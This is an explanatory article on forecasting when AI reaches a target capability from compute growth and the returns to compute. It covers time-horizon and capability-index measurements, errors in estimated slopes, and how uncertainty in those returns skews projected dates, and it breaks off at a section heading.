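# How uncertainty about the returns to computing power affects forecasts of AI progress

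## How does growth in computing power become a projected date?

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of the programming at an AI company. Some start from computing power. Developers have trained their models with more of it every year, and the models have become more capable. Both trends have been steady enough for forecasters to estimate an exchange rate, the number of doublings of capability that come with each doubling of computing power. They then guess how fast computing power will grow and how far off the target is, and divide to get a date. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know what each number measures, and the exchange rate, which is in the denominator, is poorly known.

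### Compute, algorithms and time horizons

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. Doublings are easier to use in this kind of forecast than yearly factors, because they can be added instead of multiplied. Since log₂ 5 is about 2.32, training compute doubles about 2.32 times a year, or roughly every five months.

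More operations are only part of the story. Developers also find better ways to train, so a model of any given ability takes less compute to produce each year. The yearly factor by which that requirement falls is *algorithmic progress*, and estimates of it are all over the place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. (The name may also be a bit wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better data.)

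*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor for better algorithms. If a developer uses 5 times as many operations as last year, with methods that are 3.2 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 16 times. That is 4 doublings, with 2.32 from the hardware and 1.68 from the algorithms. The worked example below uses this growth rate, which is fairly ordinary. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, assumes growth of 2.6 times a year for compute and 5 times for software, which multiply to 13. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth at over 10 times a year from pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, and at more than 30 times judging by the capabilities of the best models.

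Multiplying the two factors assumes they are independent, but they may not be. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Two of these, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer and a later rebalancing of model size against quantity of data, could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, a developer who stopped scaling up would also lose much of the algorithmic progress. This doesn't affect a forecast while both factors keep growing at their old rates, but it does once growth in compute slows.

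Capability also needs a scale. The most popular one for forecasting is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers pay skilled people to do most of the tasks, time them, and estimate the human time for the rest. They then run the AI system six times on each task, fit an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

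A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, so a system with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do other kinds of two-hour job. The 50% success rate is an average, and success varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

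METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023. The measure is now nearing its upper limit. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

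### The formula

Three numbers are enough for a date:

- *g*, compute growth, in doublings of compute per year;
- *k*, the returns to compute, in capability doublings gained per doubling of compute;
- *n*, the distance, in capability doublings between today's level and the target.

In one year compute doubles *g* times. Each of those doublings buys *k* capability doublings, so capability doubles *gk* times a year. One capability doubling therefore takes 1/(*gk*) years, and *n* of them take

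$$T = \frac{n}{gk}.$$

Suppose that effective compute doubles four times a year, that the returns are 0.5, and that the target is eight doublings of time horizon away, which would take the horizon from one hour to 256 hours, or a bit over six working weeks. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so it takes two of them to double the horizon. The horizon therefore doubles every six months, and the target arrives in four years. The inputs are round numbers for illustration, though a six-month doubling time is close to METR's 196 days. If the growth rate *g* and the number of horizon doublings *n* stay fixed, the time to the target in years is *T* = 2/*k*, which depends only on the returns *k*.

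On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, *k* is the slope of capability against compute, which economists call an elasticity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the same relation with calculus. Assuming only that time horizon is a smooth function of effective compute, the paper shows that the growth rate of the horizon equals this slope times the growth rate of effective compute. But dividing *n* by *gk* is valid only if both the slope and *g* stay constant until the target is reached.

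### Which compute?

A value of *k* can be interpreted only if we know which measure of compute it refers to. Suppose that a forecaster in the same example uses training compute instead of effective compute. They see training compute doubling 2.32 times a year and the time horizon doubling twice a year, so they calculate the returns as 2/2.32, or 0.86. Their projected date is still 8/(2.32 × 0.86), or 4 years, away, because *g* is smaller and *k* is larger than with effective compute, but their product is the same.

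But the 0.86 figure comes from attributing all the progress in those years to compute, including progress due to better algorithms. A researcher who trained small and large models by the same method would find 0.5 instead, because doubling training compute doubles effective compute when algorithms are fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate their slope in roughly this way, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families.

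So two of the four ways to pair growth with returns are sound. The table shows the result of each for the example. The arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't come from any published forecast.

| Compute growth (*g*) | Returns (*k*) | Years to target | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, 4 | With fixed algorithms, 0.5 | 4.0 | counted once |
| Training compute, 2.32 | Historical ratio, 0.86 | 4.0 | counted once |
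| Training compute, 2.32 | With fixed algorithms, 0.5 | 6.9 | left out |
| Effective compute, 4 | Historical ratio, 0.86 | 2.3 | counted twice |

The results of 2.3 and 6.9 years differ by a factor of three, even though every input is exactly right. It is easy to confuse 0.5 with 0.86, because both are slopes of time horizon against training compute and people call both "the returns to compute".

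Another option is to count *total research compute*, which includes the final training runs and all the experiments that developers run to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues prefer this one. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If experiments and training keep constant shares of the total, doubling the total lengthens the time horizon through both a bigger training run and better algorithms. The multiplier on total research compute is then *k*(1 + *r*), where *k* is the slope with fixed algorithms and *r* is the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that each doubling of experimental compute brings. In their data for OpenAI, time horizon and total research compute grew at nearly the same rate, which makes the multiplier about 1, while their slope with fixed algorithms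 is 0.454. The multiplier is higher because it includes the gains from better algorithms, so multiplying it by the growth of effective compute would again count those gains twice.

### Which capability scale?

Time horizon has a natural zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. Many capability scales have no natural zero. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the predicted score depends on the difference between them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does stretching the scale, as long as the slope for each benchmark shrinks to match. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which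 it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On that scale, GPT-5's score is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97, so the ratio is 1.46 or 1.35, depending on the version. Because the ratio changes with the choice of scale, it doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is, and "a doubling of ECI" is meaningless for the same reason.

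Differences do carry information, though, so the formula survives with a change of units. Returns become *points per doubling of compute*, the distance becomes a number of points, and the date is the distance divided by *g* times the points per doubling. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points went with one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate the 8 doublings of the running example are 40 points, and returns of 0.5 become 2.5 points per doubling of effective compute. The date is 40/(4 × 2.5), still 4 years. (One trap for anybody who takes returns from the paper by Ho and colleagues: their *k* multiplies the natural logarithm of compute, so it needs a further factor of 0.69 to give units per doubling.)

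The same conversion allows a rough check of the two scales against each other. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, that is 2.8 horizon doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's own figure for models since 2023 is 131 days. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and 5 points per doubling is approximate, but it suggests that the two scales have been measuring much the same thing.

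Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, even though the scale has a natural zero. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who estimated *k* from models with horizons in that 2-to-30-minute range would probably get a value too high for longer tasks.

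### Why split the trend at all?

METR's calendar trend gives a date without using compute. Eight doublings at 196 days each take 4.3 years. As long as *g* and *k* both stay constant, splitting the trend into these two factors does not improve the projection, because the date depends only on their product, which the calendar trend measures directly.

The split is useful when *g* changes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a simulation of how AI might automate AI research, objects to calendar extrapolation partly because compute, labour and other inputs won't keep growing at the same rates forever. Chips, investment and energy all have limits. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a more specific reason why growth could slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, and within a few years the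 top labs may hold a much larger share of the total. After that, their growth would depend more closely on how fast the world produces compute, which could well be slower.

Unlike a calendar trend, the formula can account for such news. Suppose that the growth of training compute in the running example halves, from 2.32 doublings a year to 1.16. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, effective compute doubles 2.84 times a year and the target arrives in 5.6 years instead of 4. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it halves too, and the target arrives in 8 years. The choice between kinds of compute, which didn't affect the date while growth was steady, now changes it by more than two years.

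Because of the split, the forecaster needs a separate value for *k*, which nobody knows exactly. Forecasters usually handle this by replacing each single number with a range of possible values and their probabilities, which a few statistical terms help describe. The *standard deviation* of a quantity is the typical distance of its possible values from their mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). The *relative error* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so returns of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a relative error of 20%. A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies, so a 90th percentile of 2050 means a 90% chance that the event happens before 2050. The *median* is the 50th percentile, so the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it.

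In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the people behind the AI Futures model, forecast when coding would be fully automated. The 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median mid-2032 and the 90th percentile 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it.

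## How large are the returns to a doubling of compute, and how well are they known?

The most direct measurements of *k* come from *model families*, sets of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at several sizes. The recipe is the same, so the larger models are better mainly because they were trained with more compute. In the four families with usable data, each doubling of training compute brings between about 0.44 and 0.74 doublings of time horizon, a range that includes the running example's 0.5. If compute doubles four times a year, the example's target is 4.5 years away at the low end of the range and 2.7 years away at the high end.

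### Two families, one slope

Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. For the Qwen models they inferred time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points, to which they fitted

$$\log(\text{horizon}) = \text{constant} + k \cdot \log(\text{training compute}),$$

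with a separate constant for each pairing of model family and benchmark. The constants absorb differences between the families' algorithms and between the benchmarks, so that the points have to share only the slope. That slope is about 0.454. Doubling training compute multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 2.8.

The single slope accounts for 90.6% of the variation that the constants leave unexplained (a partial R² of 0.906). The fit is worst for the largest models, which perform less well than a straight line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The 405-billion-parameter model has many more parameters than the 8-billion one but was trained on no more data, which is an inefficient use of compute. So the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could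 have reached the same training error, given the best mix of size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve fits better still, with an R² of 0.972, and its slope implies that returns fall as compute rises.

The R² of 0.949 makes the slope of 0.454 look more precisely known than it is. The 30 points are far from independent, because the same few models appear repeatedly with different benchmarks. The paper gives no interval for the slope, but a rough calculation from the R² puts the standard error at only about 5% of the slope if the points were independent. A third developer's models might also have a quite different slope. Whitfill and colleagues say that two families are too few to be decisive and are cautious about applying the estimate to other models.

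### From training compute to research compute

The historical ratio of horizon growth to growth in total research compute, about 1, is larger than 0.454 because it includes the gains from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two numbers with a model that has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is the compute that developers use for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute, *AC*. In the second, λ controls how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β controls how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

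Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. More experimental compute raises this rate, while past progress lowers it. If *E* grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*. Each doubling of experimental compute then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is the *r* in the multiplier *k*(1 + *r*).

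Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89, close to the historical ratio of about 1. A multiplier of exactly 1 would require an *r* of 1.2. The agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because the researchers had to estimate OpenAI's research compute by converting spending into operations, which meant guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them.

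A more serious problem is that the model leaves out labour. It assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so more or better researchers would make no difference. That assumption was easier to defend in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI systems were speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, the historical ratio is too low for forecasts from now on, because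 algorithms improve faster than the growth of experimental compute would suggest.

### A slope from 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues took a different route to the same quantity. They first estimated the capability of 179 models from their scores on 38 benchmarks, without using any data on compute. Then they related capability to training compute *F* with the equation

$$\text{capability} = s \cdot \ln F + b.$$

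The slope *s* is the gain from more compute, and the offset *b* rises as algorithms improve. (The paper calls this slope *k*.)

Fitting one line through all the models would give too steep a slope, because it would attribute gains from better algorithms to compute. The estimate of *s* is therefore the average of the slopes within three Llama families, which is 0.168. With that slope, *b* can be calculated for every model. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of algorithmic progress is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

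The paper also reports that, across the models METR had tested, time horizon was roughly proportional to exp(3.69 × capability), with an R² of 0.85, so multiplying *s* by 3.69 gives *k*. The table shows *k* for each family and for a single line through all the models. These *k* values are calculated from the paper's figures and don't appear in the paper.

| Models | Slope *s* | Implied returns *k* | Algorithmic progress per year, with 95% interval |
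|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 20× (7 to 50) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 8× (4 to 20) |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.81 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |

The average slope of 0.168 corresponds to returns of 0.62, well above 0.454, mostly because of the choice of families. For the two families that Whitfill and colleagues used, the table has 0.44 and 0.55, which average 0.50. Two teams using different methods therefore get similar results for the same models, while one team's results differ considerably between models. This suggests that measurement within a family is a smaller problem than variation between families.

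The standard deviation of the slope across the four families is 22% of the mean. Forecasters need the slope for models that developers haven't trained yet, so 22% is a better guide to the relative error than the standard error of the mean, which would be about 11% if the families were a random sample. Even 22% is probably too low, since all four families are from 2023 and 2024 and three are from one company.

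Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24 for the line through all the models. The interval is narrow, but they expect the estimate itself to be too high, and the family average of 0.168 falls below the interval.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched its capabilities index, which grew out of this paper, to a Bayesian method, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the benefit as better-justified uncertainty. The switch doesn't revise the slope or the sixfold figure. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new model is still fitted only to benchmark scores, with no assumption about how capability relates to compute. The switch does change the capability estimates, so refitting the slope to them could give a somewhat different result.

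### The calendar constraint

METR's doubling times constrain *k* but don't measure it, because a horizon that doubles every *D* days fixes only the product *gk*, at 365/*D*. METR published doubling times for three periods using its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The last two columns of the table are illustrative calculations that explain each doubling time in different ways. One holds effective compute growth at four doublings a year and solves for *k*. The other fixes *k* at 0.454 and training compute growth at fivefold a year, and solves for how fast algorithms must have improved.

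| Period | Doubling time, days | *gk* | *k* if *g* is 4 | Algorithmic progress per year if *k* is 0.454 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196.5 | 1.86 | 0.46 | 3.4× |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 2.79 | 0.70 | 14× |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 4.12 | 1.03 | 108× |

Over the whole period, the estimates are consistent. Returns near 0.454 require algorithms to improve by a factor of 3.4 a year, and Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 from a similar calculation, though with a very wide interval. For the period since 2024, the same returns would require algorithms to improve by a factor of about 108 a year, which is well above the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible. Either the returns have risen, or developers have been adding a kind of compute that the usual figure for training compute leaves out, or the 88.6-day doubling time, for which METR gives no interval, is partly due to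 chance over a short period.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. METR had added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because GPT-4 came before GPT-5, these changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two trends describe slightly different things.

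Later models have barely changed these estimates. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* reports that METR's fit for 26 models up to April 2026 gives a time-horizon doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days for the estimate since 2023.

The doubling time is also better known than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Every version changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting the attempts in which humans failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but an error that lengthens all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. In the running example, the higher horizons would bring the target closer by about half a doubling, or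 two to three months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for the longest tasks too short and could change the doubling time as well.

### Where the errors in the slope come from

**Distillation.** Developers often train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. The small model benefits from the larger model's training compute, but that compute isn't counted as part of its own. Small models then look too good for their size, which flattens the slope and makes *k* too low. The two teams disagree about whether this affects Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues chose the family partly because they thought it involved little distillation, whereas Ho and colleagues left it out of their main estimate and included it only when they allowed distilled models. Ho and colleagues can't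 explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 is so low, since as far as they know Meta didn't distil its smaller models. They are suspicious of the estimate but had no good reason to drop it.

Noise in benchmark scores can make the estimated return to a doubling of compute quite uncertain, even for thoroughly tested models. In September 2026, before the change of method, Epoch AI published ECI scores with 90% intervals. Llama 3.1 8B scores 115.4 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0. Both were trained on the same text, so their compute differs by about the ratio of their sizes, or 5.7 doublings. That gives a slope of 2.4 ECI points per doubling. But the interval for the smaller model runs from 104 to 121. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the slope has a relative error of about 40%. The error is smaller if the two scores tend to be wrong in the same direction. A model family with more members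 gives a more precise slope.

**Saturation.** The best models now complete most of the tasks in METR's set, and the few they fail don't distinguish well between strong models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. It is also unclear how long the longest tasks take people, because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

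**Reinforcement learning and inference compute.** None of the four families consists of *reasoning models*, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning (practice on problems, with rewards for success) and which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence. The ECI frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, while Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. The returns to compute, the growth of compute or both have changed, and a slope estimated from Llama 2 doesn't show which.

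It's also unclear what should count as compute for such models. Training compute has probably become a poor predictor of capability when developers differ in how they use it. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply an implausible 5¹²-fold improvement in a year, or about 240 million-fold. A model's score also depends on the compute it uses while answering, and hardware for that purpose has improved faster than operation counts suggest. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

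### Do better algorithms help more at larger scale?

All the estimates so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, progress would then move the line up without changing its slope. But new algorithms may save a larger proportion in larger training runs, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports this for some major innovations. Progress would then make the line steeper, so the returns to compute would rise over time, and a slope estimated from a family of older or smaller models would be too low for the frontier.

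Ho and colleagues call this the most important weakness of their approach. They say they don't have enough data to test it properly, because a test would need models with frontier algorithms at very different scales. They did roughly estimate how fast capability rises at a fixed amount of training compute. If better algorithms helped more at larger scale, capability should rise faster at larger amounts of compute. The estimates are 1.6 capability units a year at about 10²³ operations, around 0.3 near 10²⁴, and 1.2 at about 3 × 10²⁶, where there are only three models. These estimates show no consistent trend with scale, so they give little support to either side.

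Some evidence suggests that returns fall with scale. The curved fit of Whitfill and colleagues points that way, as do the ECI scores for Llama 3.1, which rise by 3.2 points per doubling of compute between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models but by only 1.4 between the 70-billion and 405-billion ones. Falling returns are compatible with scale-dependent algorithms. Each new set of algorithms could gain more per doubling than the last even if returns fall with scale within each set, and a forecaster who looks at only one model family would see only the falling returns.

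If new algorithms do depend on scale, algorithmic progress would slow down when growth in compute does. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this possible but counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic as evidence against it. This seems like fairly weak evidence, because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so its researchers haven't had to make progress without larger training runs.

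### Noisy compute figures make dates too late

Developers of frontier models rarely publish their training compute, so analysts estimate it from hardware, spending or comparisons with similar models. Errors in these estimates make the fitted slope less precise and, on average, too low. Statisticians call this downward bias *attenuation*.

Let *x* be the true number of doublings of compute behind a model, and let its time horizon, also in doublings, be *y* = *a* + *kx* + *e*, where *e* is noise in the horizon. An analyst doesn't see *x*. They see *x* + *u*, where *u* is an error unrelated to *x* and *e*. A regression calculates the slope as the covariance of the two observed quantities divided by the variance of the observed compute. The error *u* has no covariance with *y*, so the numerator is the same as it would be with perfect data, *k* times the variance of *x*. The denominator is larger,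 because it includes the variance of the error:

$$\text{estimated slope} = k \cdot \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}.$$

The errors spread the points out sideways without moving them up or down, so the line through them is flatter. The noise *e* in the horizon moves points up and down at random, which makes the slope less certain but leaves it right on average. A larger sample doesn't reduce attenuation, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

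The projected time to the target is inversely proportional to *k*, so underestimating the slope makes that time too long, by a factor of 1 + σ*u*²/σ*x*². Suppose that true returns are 0.5, as in the running example. The models in the sample have a standard deviation of 3 doublings of compute (σ*x*), and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings (σ*u*), so a typical estimate of compute is wrong by a factor of nearly 3. The estimated slope is then 0.5 × 9/(9 + 2.25), or 0.4, and the projected time is 2/0.4, or 5 years, instead of the correct 4.

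Attenuation gets worse if the analyst controls for release date, which is the obvious way to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Later models generally use more compute, so release date accounts for much of the true variation in compute but none of the measurement error. If it accounts for three quarters of the true variation, the remaining true variance falls from 9 to 2.25, which equals the variance of the error. The estimated slope then falls to 0.25, and the forecast time to reach the target rises to 8 years.

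Attenuation may have affected a regression that Ho and colleagues ran as a check on their main method. They regressed capability on compute and release date together, which gave algorithmic progress of about 20 times a year and a gain of 0.37 capability units a year at fixed compute. Together these imply a slope of about 0.12, compared with 0.168 from the families. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to compute and algorithms having grown together so closely that a regression can't reliably separate their effects. Attenuation would also lower the slope, but there is no way to know how much of the difference it explains.

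Errors in compute should bias the slopes from model families much less, because Meta and Alibaba published the size of their models and the amount of training text, which give good compute figures. The line through all the models is too steep, because better algorithms in the larger models raise its slope by more than errors in compute seem to lower it. The formula for the bias also assumes that errors are unrelated to the true value. That assumption fails if analysts fill gaps with an average for similar models. Their figures then vary too little instead of too much, and most of the bias disappears.

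An analyst can check the slope and the compute growth rate against METR's calendar trend. In the first version of the example, multiplying a slope of 0.4 by the correct compute growth of 4 doublings a year gives 1.6 horizon doublings a year, or one every 228 days. The horizon has actually been doubling every 183 days. A gap like that can show that the slope or the growth rate is too low, but not which one.

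## How does error in the returns widen and skew the date?

Attenuation pushes the date later. Ordinary random error in *k* is equally likely to push it earlier or later, but because *k* is in the denominator, an error of a given size delays the date by more than it can bring it forward. In the running example, the target is 2/*k* years away. If the returns turn out to be 0.6 instead of 0.5, the target arrives in 3.3 years, eight months early. If they turn out to be 0.4, it arrives in 5 years, a year late. The imbalance grows with the size of the error. Returns of 0.75 bring the target forward by 16 months, while returns of 0.25 delay it by four years.

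To get a range of dates, suppose that *k* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.125, a relative error of 25%. That is slightly more than the 22% spread among the four model families, which probably understates the error. Compute growth is also uncertain, and its error may be linked to the error in *k*, but this calculation fixes growth at four doublings a year.

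There is a 5% chance that *k* is below 0.294, in which case the target takes more than 2/0.294, or 6.8, years. There is also a 5% chance that *k* is above 0.706, in which case the target takes less than 2.8 years. The 5th percentile of the date is therefore 1.2 years before the median of 4.0 years, and the 95th percentile is 2.8 years after it, even though the errors in *k* are symmetric.

### A rule of thumb, and where it fails

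Write the true returns as the forecaster's estimate times (1 + *e*), so that *e* is the proportional error. If *T*₀ is the date calculated from the estimate, the actual date is

$$T = \frac{T_0}{1+e} = T_0\,(1 - e + e^2 - e^3 + \dots),$$

as long as *e* is between −1 and 1. When *e* is small, its square is much smaller, and *T* is roughly *T*₀(1 − *e*). Returns that are 5% lower than expected make the date about 5% later. It follows that the relative error of the date is roughly equal to the relative error of *k*. Statisticians call this approximation the *delta method*. It amounts to replacing the curve 2/*k* with its tangent at the central estimate.

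With a relative error of 25%, the rule gives the date a standard deviation of 1 year and a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 2.4 to 5.6 years, but the true range is 2.8 to 6.8 years. The rule's dates are too early at both ends because the curve lies above its tangent. The late end is off by more than a year. If returns were zero, the rule would put the target 8 years away, but the target would never arrive.

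The table repeats the comparison for smaller errors. Its figures are illustrative calculations for the running example, where *k* is normally distributed and the median date is 4 years.

| Relative error of *k* | Range by the delta method, years | True range, years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 to 4.3 | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| 10% | 3.3 to 4.7 | 3.4 to 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.7 to 5.3 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| 25% | 2.4 to 5.6 | 2.8 to 6.8 |

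With 10% error in *k*, the delta method is wrong by a month or two, which hardly matters. With 20% error, it misses the late end of the range by about eight months. When only *k* is uncertain, the method is unnecessary for finding the range, because dividing 2 by the percentiles of *k* gives the exact answer. It is still useful for quick estimates and for seeing why a better estimate of *k* narrows the range of dates in about the same proportion.

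### The mean date is later than the median

Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Its mean, 0.5, gives a date of 4 years. But the two possible dates are 5 years and 3.33 years, and their mean is 4.17 years.

The expansion above gives the general result. Average each term over the possible errors. The average of *e* is zero, because the estimate is right on average, and the average of *e*² is the square of the relative error, which can be written *c*². To second order, then,

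$$\text{mean of } \frac{1}{k} \approx \frac{1}{\text{mean of } k}\,(1 + c^2).$$

In the two-value example *c* is 20%, so the formula gives 4 × 1.04, or 4.16 years, very close to the true mean. When *c* is 25% it gives 4.25 years. The terms that the formula drops bring this to about 4.3. (That figure leaves out returns below 0.1, which have a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. Returns near zero can make the mean infinite, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves for an uncertain growth parameter in a model of runaway AI progress.)

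Error in the returns doesn't move the median date. Higher returns always mean an earlier date, so the median value of *k* gives the median date. The mean, unlike the median, depends on how late the late dates are. With a relative error of 25%, there is only a 39% chance of reaching the target after the mean date. The most likely date, at 3.6 years, is earlier than both the median and the mean.

A forecaster who runs a model once, with every parameter at its central value, gets a date earlier than the mean arrival date. The gap is about 1% of the waiting time if the relative error is 10%, and 6 to 8% if it is 25%. In the running example, it is about four months. Whether this matters depends on how the forecast is used. Somebody who pays a fixed sum every year until the target arrives should budget for the mean. To judge whether the target will probably arrive by 2030, a reader needs the median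 or, better, the probability that it will.

"Central value" is also ambiguous when the distribution of *k* is itself skewed. Forecasters often use a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of *k* is normal, because it rules out negative returns. If such a distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a relative error of 25%, its median is 0.485. A single run with the mean returns gives 4.0 years, which is earlier than both the median date of 4.12 years and the mean date of 4.25. For a lognormal, the mean date is exactly 1 + *c*² times the single-run date.

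Very late dates can separate the mean from the median by decades. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an old survey of AI experts, whose answer options began with 2012. The experts gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. A few answers centuries away raise the mean, and no answer can be centuries in the past to balance them. This gap comes from disagreement between people rather than from dividing by an uncertain rate, but very late dates affect the mean in the same way in both cases.

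### The error grows with distance

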